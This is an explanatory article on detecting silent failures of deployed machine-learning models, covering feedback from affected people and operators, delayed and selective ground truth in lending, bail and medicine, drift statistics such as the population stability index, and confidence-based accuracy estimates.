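# Detecting failures of deployed machine-learning models through feedback from affected people and operator review

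## What is a silent failure, and who is in a position to notice it?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these models to estimate whether applicants will repay loans, hospitals use them to identify patients at risk, insurers and public agencies use them to sort claims, and software companies use them to run chat assistants. Once a model is in use, the people responsible for it need to check whether it still works, which engineers call monitoring.

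A silent failure occurs when a model produces wrong outputs while the software around it runs normally and raises no alarm. Ordinary software tends to break more visibly, as when a page fails to load or a program crashes. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that serve large language models, distinguishes silent failures from loud ones by what engineers can see. Loud failures produce error codes, crashes or time-outs, and incident teams handle them well. Silent failures return HTTP 200, the web code for a successful request, and pass every health check while getting the task wrong, so nothing flags them and they persist.

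### One loan application

An invented applicant shows how this can happen. She earns 3,200 a month and pays 480 a month on existing debts. The bank's software gathers her form, her credit file and a payroll record, and turns them into features, the handful of numbers that the model takes as input. One feature is the share of her income that goes on debt, here 15%. From the features the model computes a score, say a 6% chance of default. The bank lends if the score is below a threshold of 10% and refuses if it is above, so she gets the loan. Whether she repays it over the next few years is the ground truth, or label, which is the true outcome or correct answer that someone can check the model's output against.

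Suppose the payroll supplier starts sending fortnightly pay instead of monthly pay, and nobody tells the bank. Her record now shows 1,477, which the software still treats as a month's income. The debt share therefore comes out at 32.5%, the score rises to 14%, and the bank refuses her. A check for absurd values doesn't catch the figure, because many applicants do earn 1,477 a month. The score of 14% is also valid, the server returns its success code, and the refusal letter goes out on time. To raise an alarm, the software would need to compare its score with the right answer, which will probably never exist for a refused applicant, because nobody can observe whether she repays a loan she didn't get.

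Silent failures can also start outside the payroll feed. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. Four of the groups worked in banking or financial technology. Participants described failures at most stages between data and decision. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Others described feature tables that had stopped updating, a feature that arrived empty, and thresholds that nobody had adjusted after the model improved. A practitioner in financial technology described a mistaken change to the decision rules that was technically valid, so "the system behaves normally" but takes the wrong action. In a case like that, the model itself may be working correctly. Someone at a bank guessed that the organisation had about a hundred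 times as many rules as models, so checking only the models would leave much of the system unmonitored.

In a similar real case, the credit bureau Equifax sold inaccurate credit scores after it put "test code" on a live server that ran a scoring model, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's enforcement page *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. The faulty code dated from March 2022 and hundreds of thousands of consumers had wrong scores, according to a National Consumer Law Center press release (NCLC, 2025). This was a coding error, not a machine-learning fault, but a lender looking at one of those scores would have had no more reason to suspect it than the bank in the example.

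Errors can also arrive with every line of code intact, because the world has moved. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to outcomes. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, write the main forms as changes in probability distributions:

- Feature drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. More young people apply for loans.
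- Prediction drift is a change in P(Ŷ), the mix of model outputs. The average score creeps up.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of an outcome given the inputs. A large local employer closes, and the same income and debts now carry a higher risk of default.

Concept drift usually makes a model less accurate, and it can happen while the inputs look the same as before. Statistical tests on inputs and scores can detect the other two forms without ground truth, but a shift only suggests that the model may be failing. Leest and colleagues stress that some shifts are harmless and that a model can fail without any detectable shift.

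### The people around the decision

In the loan example, the bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. The developer, which built the model, may be a different company. Loan officers are operators if they use the score, check it or can overrule it in individual cases. The applicant is an affected person, someone subject to a decision based partly on the model's output, whether or not she uses the system or knows it exists.

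Much of the industry's vocabulary does not distinguish users from the people a model affects. This often matters little for a chat assistant, because the person who asks the question also gets the bad answer. In lending, the user is the loan officer, or there is no user, and the applicant only receives a letter. A bank could therefore collect excellent feedback from its users without hearing from anyone it had wrongly refused.

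The applicant also has only part of the information. She knows what she earns and that the bank turned her down. Unless the letter tells her, she doesn't know what income the bank had on record, what score she got, what the threshold was, or whether the same thing happened to her neighbour. CFPB (2025), the consent order in the Equifax case, similarly states that consumers cannot prevent errors in their credit files or predict "when or how" they will happen.

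### From a signal to a repair

Noticing a problem is the start of a longer process, which published accounts divide up differently. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of incident records at Microsoft, uses four steps: detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, uses six: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. When a person raises the alarm, the process also needs separate steps for checking whether the person is right and whether the fix worked. The resulting failure-detection loop consists of signal, triage, verification, diagnosis, repair and a check on the repair.

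The signal might be a phone call from the applicant saying that she earns more than the bank seems to think. In triage, someone decides how urgent the problem is and which team should handle it. Choosing the right team can be hard. At Microsoft, many generative-AI incidents had to move from one team to another, which Chen and colleagues attribute to people, rather than automated monitors, having reported them.

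A complaint alone doesn't establish an error, because many correct refusals are also unwelcome. Verifying the complaint means checking it against evidence, in this case by comparing her payslip with the bank's record.

Diagnosis looks for the cause of a symptom, and one symptom can have several possible causes. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shopping site whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and an alert fires. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the team should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If someone changed a data format upstream, the fault is in the pipeline. A team in one of the focus groups had spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives back to a configuration change in the source data.

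In the loan example, repair means correcting the income conversion and then reconsidering the applicants whom the bank refused while it was wrong. Engineers under time pressure often apply a quick fix without correcting the underlying cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues classified in detail, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes, because on-call staff preferred quick measures such as returning to an earlier version.

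It is easy to skip checking whether a repair has worked. Equifax shows what can happen then, though again machine learning was not the issue. When a consumer successfully disputed an item, the company deleted it from the credit file, but its matching rules were so strict that the same item could return if, for instance, a new debt collector bought the debt and resubmitted it. The CFPB found that Equifax had no code for disputes about reappearing items and logged them as if there had been no earlier dispute.

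The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found broad and mostly automated support for detecting problems and sending alerts, but investigation and response still depended heavily on people. Few sources used human feedback to detect problems, and only two of the 94 monitored concept drift. Even for the automated support, the evidence is thin. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 had no formal evaluation and nine included tests in live production.

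### What different people can notice

Human signals come from reports and appeals by affected people, operators' review of individual cases, and monitoring of failures and impacts over time.

A report is a statement by an affected person or an operator that a particular output was wrong or harmful, and an appeal is a formal request to have a decision reconsidered. Affected people are best at spotting wrong facts about themselves and harm that follows a decision, and these problems may not show up in the deployer's data. They are poor at spotting errors in their own favour, and an applicant who gets a loan that the bank should have refused has little reason to report it. One person also can't easily tell that the model has become slightly worse for everybody.

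Operators see the applicant's file alongside the model's score. A loan officer who has the payslip could catch the 1,477, and after the third such case in a week might suspect the payroll feed. But a fully automated refusal may never reach an operator. Much of this review is informal. A practitioner at an e-commerce company told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", and others said they had learned of problems through "an angry phone call".

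Failure monitoring means recording and counting a system's errors and near misses over time. Impact monitoring means measuring what happens to people as a result of its decisions. Either can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single case, such as a jump in refusals among applicants with fortnightly pay. But counts and trends don't show which of those refusals were wrong, and impacts are hard to measure when a decision makes it impossible to see what would have happened otherwise. One financial-technology team in the focus groups scored a small part of its traffic without acting on the scores, so that it could see what would have happened anyway. Other teams said that regulation or business risk prevented them from doing this. An industrial-technology team asked the customers concerned whether an intervention had been appropriate. A group at a bank also wanted to collect customer feedback,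 but its product had nowhere for customers to give it.

### How often people notice first

The most direct evidence on how teams learn that a model is broken comes from a small survey of practitioners in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek et al., 2025). When asked how they determine that a model is not functioning properly, 19 participants chose user feedback, the most common answer, while 16 chose monitoring tools and 7 chose system crashes. When asked separately for their top five challenges with models in production, 19 participants chose silent failure, more than chose any other challenge.

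These numbers are weak evidence. Of 85 people who consented to take part, 33 finished the questionnaire, and the researchers kept 30 of the responses. They recruited through their own contacts, social media and mailing lists, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. Participants could give several answers, and only three more chose user feedback than chose monitoring tools. Six said they had no experience of models in production. The researchers were also using the survey to test their own protocol, which they designed partly to make silent failures visible. "User feedback" meant feedback from end users, which leaves out people like the refused applicant.

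*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey. Of the 91 practitioners asked about their monitoring techniques, 47% named automated monitoring, 19% manual monitoring and only 9% reliance on user feedback, while 23% did not monitor at all. This result and the previous one may well both be right, because the questions differ and a team that runs automated monitoring as its official method can still hear about a wrong output from a customer. In the same survey, 44% said that finding and fixing a problem took one to two days and 12% said more than a week, but these answers can cover only the problems that somebody found.

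Incident records are more reliable than recollection. Chen and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in the company's other cloud services. Users often reported the cases in which the model returned invalid output. Part of the gap is probably because the generative-AI services were immature. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. The figures cover only one company, and the share may have changed since early 2024.

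### What NIST found in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent account of the field's difficulties. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, attended by 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. The report concentrates on generative AI. It records what practitioners and researchers consider difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is.

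Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the infrastructure delivers a steady service. Human factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of people's interactions with the system. The other three categories cover security, compliance with laws and policies, and large-scale impacts on people. A refused loan applicant does not fit neatly into these categories. Human factors monitoring could miss her because she never interacts with the system, and one wrong refusal is hardly a large-scale impact.

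Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature excerpts, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. They list feedback loops between people and AI systems as under-researched. One attendee called the loop something "we're not thinking about enough", and another asked how to bring public input into monitoring at all.

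Collecting feedback is also a burden. One attendee warned that people will ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people will answer them. Citing Dai and colleagues, the report adds that people may stay silent because reporting takes too much effort or because they don't know they can report. Attendees also asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the findings, but they didn't settle on an answer.

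Under functionality, the report lists missing ground truth as a barrier, quoting Dolin and colleagues' description of post-deployment labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Without these labels, an evaluator often cannot reliably tell whether an output was correct, so a complaint about the model is as hard to verify as the model's own score.

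## Why do true outcomes arrive late, in part or never?

The ground truth for a decision can be missing or misleading for four reasons. Too little time may have passed, which is the only one of these problems that waiting helps with. The decision may have prevented anyone from seeing the outcome. Acting on the model's output may have changed the outcome. In some fields, people don't agree on what the right answer was.

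### Delay

The blind period is the time between a decision and the arrival of its ground truth. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) cites earlier research that puts it at days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims and clinical outcomes. Some clinical models have a shorter wait. For example, a hospital that predicts unplanned readmissions within 30 days knows the outcome after 30 days.

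When a cardholder reports a strange charge, the bank has a confirmed case of card fraud. Hardly anyone confirms a genuine purchase, so the bank assumes a payment was genuine if enough time passes without a complaint. According to Solozobov, payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model. If the cardholder never notices a fraud, the bank records the payment as a correct approval.

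Credit defaults take longer to appear, partly because of how lenders define them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studies a lender that counted a loan as bad after at least three consecutive months of delinquency. Under such a rule, a three-month-old loan can hardly be bad yet, whatever the borrower's finances.

An invented example shows what this does to a comparison. A lender grants 1,000 loans in January. After three months 2 of them are bad, and after twelve months 50 are. In the autumn a large local employer closes, and the 1,000 loans granted in October are twice as risky at every age. The following January the lender compares the two groups:

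| Loans granted in | Bad at three months | Bad at twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 50 |
| October | 4 | not yet known |

The latest figures are 5% for the January loans and 0.4% for the October loans, so lending appears to have become more than ten times safer when it has become twice as risky. Comparing the groups at the same age corrects the direction, with 4 bad loans from October against 2 from January, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive. If the true rate were still 2 in 1,000, chance alone would produce four or more bad loans about one time in seven. At twelve months the lender can expect about 100 bad loans from October against 50 from January, which is a clear difference, but by then it has made nine more months of loans with the same model. Similarly, a fast-growing lender's overall default rate can fall simply because more of its loans are too young to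 have gone bad.

Organisations add their own delays. Solozobov points out that regulated financial firms need time to check and approve software changes, and estimates that half a year or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it with true outcomes. In medicine, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that patients may already have suffered significant harm by the time clinicians detect a decline in a model.

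### Selective labels

However long a bank waits, it won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its data has selective labels, meaning that ground truth exists only for cases decided one way. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the bank approves 600, and 30 of those (5%) default. A dashboard that counts only approved applicants would show 95% accuracy. But anywhere from 0 to 400 of the refused applicants would have repaid, so the bank has made between 30 and 430 wrong decisions, and its accuracy across all applicants is between 57% and 97%.

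Approved applicants can be a poor guide to the rest. Kozodoi and colleagues could test this because their lender, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the usual way, so judging all applicants by the approved ones would have greatly understated the risk. The random sample also contained many people who repaid, presumably including some whom the lender would normally have turned away. It is unclear how many, because combining the two percentages with the data set's counts of approved and refused applications would imply a bad rate above 100% among the refused, which means the samples can't all reflect the same mix of applicants.

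The term "selective labels" comes from research on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) considers models that predict whether a defendant will fail to return to court, which can be observed only if the judge releases the defendant. Judges also notice things that the data omit, such as a defendant's behavior in court. If they use these impressions well, the defendants they detain are riskier than released defendants with the same recorded data. A model trained on the released defendants will then underestimate the risk of those detained.

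#### Filling the gap by calculation

The cheapest response is to estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues randomly label each refused applicant as repaying or defaulting, using a default probability from an earlier score. They compute the model's accuracy on approved and refused applicants together, then repeat the process with new random labels and average the results. In their experiments, this predicted real performance better than measuring accuracy on approved loans alone, and using it to choose an acceptance rate suggested a profit improvement of about 8%. They found smaller gains from using inferred labels to train a better model.

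But this is partly circular as a way of detecting failures. If the earlier score was wrong, for instance because of a misread income, the made-up labels will tend to confirm the mistake.

Another common correction gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. It fails when some kinds of applicant are never approved, because no approved applicants resemble them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the data record everything relevant. Its partial substitute uses cases where experts consistently make the same decision, and assumes that a consistent refusal was probably right. That assumption is risky if the experts share a prejudice.

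*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact answer. Among people with the same recorded details, whether someone gets a label must be unrelated to their outcome, and everyone must have had some chance of getting one. A bank that refuses every applicant with a score above 10% violates the second condition by design.

#### Random decisions

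A bank can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by lending to a small random sample of them. Suppose the model refuses 400 applicants, and the bank picks 20 of them at random and lends to them anyway. If 14 repay, the best estimate is that 70% of the 400, or 280 people, would have repaid. With only 20 loans, the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 190 to 340 people. Before the experiment, the number could have been anywhere from 0 to 400. The estimate also doesn't depend on any assumptions about who the refused applicants are.

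The lender takes on six defaults, where 20 ordinary loans would have produced about one. About 1,300 of the 1,967 random loans in Spain went bad, roughly 530 more than at the lender's usual rate. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a sample "very costly" for this reason, and most research on the problem has had to do without one.

Experimental loans can also harm applicants. Someone who defaults is left with debt and a damaged credit file, while others with the same prospects are refused by lottery. A lender can limit the harm by keeping the loans small, or by choosing only applicants who narrowly miss the approval threshold, though it then learns nothing about those further away. It has no reason to randomly refuse applicants it would normally approve, since a refusal yields no label.

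In bail and medicine the ethical objections are much stronger. A randomly released defendant may hurt somebody, and a patient without treatment may die.

#### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Human decision-makers often differ enough in leniency that comparing them can substitute for an experiment. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and 18 of those released fail to return to court. A stricter judge releases 70 out of 100, and 12 of those fail to return.

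To compare the model with the stricter judge, an evaluator starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record. The evaluator then removes the 20 people the model scored as riskiest, as if they had been detained, which leaves 70. If 10 of those 20 failed to return, 8 failures remain. The model has then matched the stricter judge's release rate with 8 failures instead of 12.

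The comparison works even if judges act on information that nobody recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues took a similar approach to bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), contraction showed that algorithms outperformed some judges in reducing recidivism. The paper develops the idea more formally by treating the assignment to a judge as an instrumental variable, something that shifts the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome.

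Contraction provides no outcomes for the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. It also needs several decision-makers, so it is little help to a bank where one model applies one threshold to everybody.

#### Stating bounds

A deployer that can use none of these methods can still state a range, and for some questions the range is fairly narrow. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working for a small-loans company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. If the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. It had no repayment record for applicants the officers had refused but the model would have approved.

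When a proposed lending model is compared with a bank's current decisions, the missing outcomes create uncertainty only for refused applicants whom the model would approve. Suppose the model would approve 100 of the 400 applicants the bank refused and agree with the bank about everybody else. Each of those 100 would either repay, making the bank's refusal an error, or default, making the model's approval an error. The model would therefore make between 100 fewer and 100 more errors than the bank. The other 300 don't affect this range because both the bank and the model would refuse them.

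A randomised trial can do better while leaving every decision to a human. D'Amour is commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that such a trial reveals the exact difference in error rates between officers with and without AI help, apart from sampling error. Suppose each group handles 1,000 applications:

- Officers with AI help approve 620, of whom 25 default and 595 repay.
- Officers without it approve 600, of whom 30 default and 570 repay.

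Because applications were assigned to officers at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay if given a loan. The officers with AI help approved 25 more of these people, so they must have wrongly refused about 25 fewer. The bank can work this out without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. The method assumes that repayment depends on whether someone got the loan, not on how the officer reached the decision. The bank still doesn't know the total number of wrongful refusals.

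D'Amour notes that defaults mainly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mainly hurt the applicant. A lender that tracks only its default rate therefore measures only the errors that mainly hurt the lender.

### Model-altered outcomes

In hospitals the outcome often does arrive, but treatment may have changed it. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the illnesses. The records then show 30 ill patients out of 100 alerts, a precision of 30%, although the prediction was right for 60%. (Precision, which medical researchers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be positive.)

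A more effective treatment would make the same model look worse. A less effective treatment can also hide a decline in the model. If the model deteriorates until only 40 of its 100 flagged patients would have fallen ill without treatment, and the treatment now prevents only 10 of those illnesses, the records still show 30.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite distortion for patients the model rates as low-risk. If clinicians follow the model, the patients who go untreated are mostly the safer ones, so the measured share of low-risk predictions that prove correct is too high. A hospital can therefore underestimate how good its alerts are while overestimating how safe it is to ignore a low score.

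#### Watching the untreated patients

One way around this is to look only at patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment has altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is valid. The method compares each of these patients' outcomes with the risk expected for someone with that score, and keeps a running total of the differences. The differences roughly cancel until the relationship between the model's scores and outcomes changes, after which they accumulate. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare.

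This works only if one of two assumptions holds. The simpler one is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same score and the same values of any other recorded factors in the analysis, those whom doctors treated would have fared the same without treatment as those whom doctors left untreated. This fails if doctors identify and treat the sicker patients using warning signs that aren't in the data.

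The alternative allows for such hidden signs as long as their effect stays constant. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain score would fall ill without treatment, but doctors pick out the sicker ones to treat, so only 30% of those left untreated fall ill, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the true risk later rises to 48% and the gap stays the same, the untreated rate rises to 38%, and the monitor correctly detects the 8-point increase. But if doctors have also become better at picking out the sick, and the gap has widened to 18 points, the untreated rate stays at 30% and the monitor detects nothing. In a simulation where the doctors' behaviour changed at the same moment as the risk, the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such exact timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know precisely when the model went wrong.

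Heavy reliance on the model can also hide its failures. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. Detection took much longer when the model went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated, but reliance made little difference when the model went wrong just as much for low-risk patients.

Feng and colleagues also tried the method on past records from 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. The alarm went off in late 2020, although the running total had started rising in May. The pandemic had changed which patients were having surgery, and the department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the alarm alone couldn't identify the cause. The researchers had set the false-alarm probability at 20%, which is fairly high, and assumed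 that outcomes become known immediately. In a field where outcomes take a long time to arrive, that wait would add to the months the monitor needed here.

#### Randomising treatment

The 2023 study examines whether randomising treatment would solve the problem. In its example, a model predicts readmission within 30 days, and the clinician can discharge the patient with or without a follow-up appointment. If a hospital assigns follow-up by a lottery with known odds, it can correct for unequal treatment by weighting patients. A patient who went without follow-up, and had a one-in-five chance of doing so, counts as five patients. Without a lottery, the hospital must estimate the odds from clinicians' behaviour and assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. It can't verify that assumption. Every patient must also have had some chance of either option, which is less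 likely when a model is very accurate because clinicians follow it more closely.

In the simulations, ignoring the problem gave erratic results, sometimes the fastest alarm and sometimes one of the slowest. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up, because it left fewer of them to observe. With or without randomisation, the most sensitive method was to check whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients. This method doesn't require every patient to have a chance of both options, but without randomisation it still requires conditional exchangeability. Its alarms are also harder to interpret, since they may come from a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

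All of these methods measure whether the prediction was right, but determining whether patients did better because of the alert requires a comparison group.

Lending can combine altered outcomes with selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker whose published scoring rule changes the population it scores, and who then sees outcomes only for people who score above a threshold. For instance, if applicants learn that a bank rewards low card balances, some will pay off their cards just before applying. A low balance may then predict repayment less well than before, but the bank can check this only among the people it approves.

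### No agreed truth

Whether a borrower repaid is a matter of record. But experienced people can read the same file and disagree about whether a social media post is harassment or a joke, or whether a child's home is unsafe enough to justify intervention. Reviewing such a case gives the deployer a judgement that another reviewer might not share.

A model's measured accuracy depends on who reviews its decisions. Suppose two equally experienced moderators each decide whether to keep or remove the same 100 posts, and they agree on 80. A model that matches one of them on 90 posts could match the other on anywhere from 70 to 90. Its score could therefore drop by up to 20 points when a different moderator takes over the reviews. A change in the site's rules can also lower the score, because removals that were correct last month may now count as errors.

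Child welfare has selective labels as well as disagreement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-maltreatment hotline, where an outcome is available only if a worker decides that a call deserves investigation. Even then, the record contains the investigator's conclusion. An agency could instead count how many children it later removed from their homes, but removal is also the agency's decision.

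Medical schools have a version of this problem that predates machine learning. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on using algorithms to select medical students, describes the lack of consensus on what makes a good doctor as "the criterion problem". Earlier research often used supervisors' ratings as the outcome. A model can be trained to predict those ratings, but the supervisors may have been wrong.

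Measurable substitutes for true outcomes have a similar weakness. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of using health care costs to estimate how much care someone needs. A sick person who can't get to a doctor has low costs, so a model that rates her as healthy will look accurate. The paper recommends documenting who chose the labels and how they produced them, with a warning wherever labels depended on individual discretion. Without that record, a reviewer handling her complaint could see her low costs and conclude that the model was right.

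## What can statistics on inputs and scores detect without true outcomes?

A bank that is waiting for repayments still has every application and score, and software can easily compare this month's with last year's. The simplest checks measure how far the inputs and scores have shifted. More advanced methods estimate the model's accuracy, or are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift is causing errors. All of these methods can reveal problems sooner than complaints from the people affected, but none can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

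### The population stability index

The most common measure in financial services is the population stability index, or PSI. Analysts sort scores into bins and compare the share of applicants in each bin during a reference period, *e*, with the share now, *a*. They then add up one term for each bin:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

A term is zero if the bin's share hasn't changed and positive if it has moved in either direction. Suppose a bank uses three bins, and the shares go from 50/30/20% to 30/30/40%:

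| Risk bin | Last year | This month | *a* − *e* | ln(*a* / *e*) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The index is about 0.24. Firms typically treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, so this would trigger an alarm. Solozobov points out that the 0.2 threshold has no theoretical basis and that its error rates are unknown.

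A fixed alarm level is a problem because the index depends on the choice of bins and the number of applicants. If the bank merges its low and medium bins, the same applicants go from an 80/20% split to a 60/40% split, and the index is 0.196, just below the alarm level of 0.2. With ten equal bins and only 100 applicants in each period, chance alone would push the index above 0.2 roughly a third of the time. With 100,000 applicants in each period, chance contributes almost nothing, and an index of 0.02 would be strong evidence of a real shift.

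The index also doesn't show whether the scores are right. A value of 0.24 could arise because a recession has made more applicants risky and the model has correctly given them higher scores, or because a payroll supplier has switched to fortnightly pay, as in the earlier loan example, and the higher scores are wrong. The payroll fault could also change the index far too little to notice. If it moves 2% of all applicants from the low bin to the high one, the index is about 0.003, even though all of those applicants have the wrong score and could tell the bank what they really earn.

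### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many models output a probability with each decision. A model is calibrated if 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 turn out positive, 80% of those it scores at 0.8, and so on. A calibrated model's probabilities also show how often its decisions should be right.

Suppose a hospital model gives four patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of needing intensive care, and flags anyone above 0.5. It flags the first three, and each flag's chance of being correct equals that patient's score. It doesn't flag the fourth, which has a 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 chance of being correct. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 3.0 out of four, so the estimated accuracy is 75%.

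The same scores give an expected precision of about 77%, the average of the three flagged scores. They also give a margin of error for accuracy, which should fall between about 71% and 79% in 95% of batches of 500 patients with the same mix of scores. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the model is calibrated, average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy and gets closer to the true figure as the batch grows.

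Now suppose a new treatment, which isn't among the model's inputs, cuts the risk for patients like the first three by 20 percentage points. Their true probabilities are now 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The expected number of correct decisions falls to 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.4, or 60%. But the scores haven't changed, so the estimate is still 75%. The margin of error is also unchanged, because it allows for chance but not for errors in the probabilities.

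Faulty data can break calibration in the same way. In the loan example, the misread payslip raised the predicted risk of default from 6% to 14%, and an estimate based on the scores would use the 14%.

#### How large the errors get

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, using seven types of model and batches of 500 cases. Logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of model, was almost perfectly calibrated at first, and the estimate of its accuracy was wrong by only 1.4 percentage points. In one scenario, they made hard cases more common, and the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 52%. The estimate missed nearly all of this fall and was wrong by 27 points. Two more flexible models stayed calibrated on the shifted data, and their estimates were wrong by about 1 point. A team therefore can't assume that a model calibrated before launch will stay calibrated.

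The same researchers then tried real data in Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*. They trained a model on each of eight public data sets and tested it on cases from the same population and on cases from a different one. On the familiar cases, the estimate of accuracy was off by less than half a point on average. The results for the unfamiliar cases varied much more:

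| Data set | Accuracy, familiar cases (%) | Accuracy, unfamiliar cases (%) | Fall (points) | Error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 94.2 | 58.6 | 35.6 | 31.6 |
| College Scorecard | 95.7 | 87.9 | 7.8 | under 0.1 |
| Hypertension | 67.0 | 60.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Diabetes | 87.7 | 83.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Hospital readmission | 66.6 | 62.5 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Food stamps | 84.9 | 82.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
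| Income | 83.1 | 81.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Unemployment | 97.3 | 96.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the errors are small, as Kivimäki and colleagues stress, but so are most of the falls, and in five of the eight data sets the error was at least two-thirds the size of the fall. The published errors don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. If they were too high, as in the intensive-care example, a team watching the estimates for those five data sets would have seen at most a third of the decline. The earlier paper avoided this benchmark on the grounds that all of its data sets contain concept drift, which may explain many of the errors.

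Two of the four researchers who wrote both papers work at NannyML, whose monitoring library uses the method. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bern tested it independently in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained models to recognise three conditions on chest X-rays from three public collections, and tested each model on images from its own collection and from the other two. Across all the methods they compared, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on images from the same collection and about 5 points on images from the others.

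Accuracy was easier to estimate than precision, but hospitals need to know both. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that never flags anybody is 95% accurate. For precision, the estimate based on plain confidence scores "failed dramatically", which Flühmann and colleagues attribute to poor calibration. Their own methods, which adjust the estimates separately for flagged and unflagged cases, did better on average. They were comparing their own methods with a rival's, though they also reported where their own failed.

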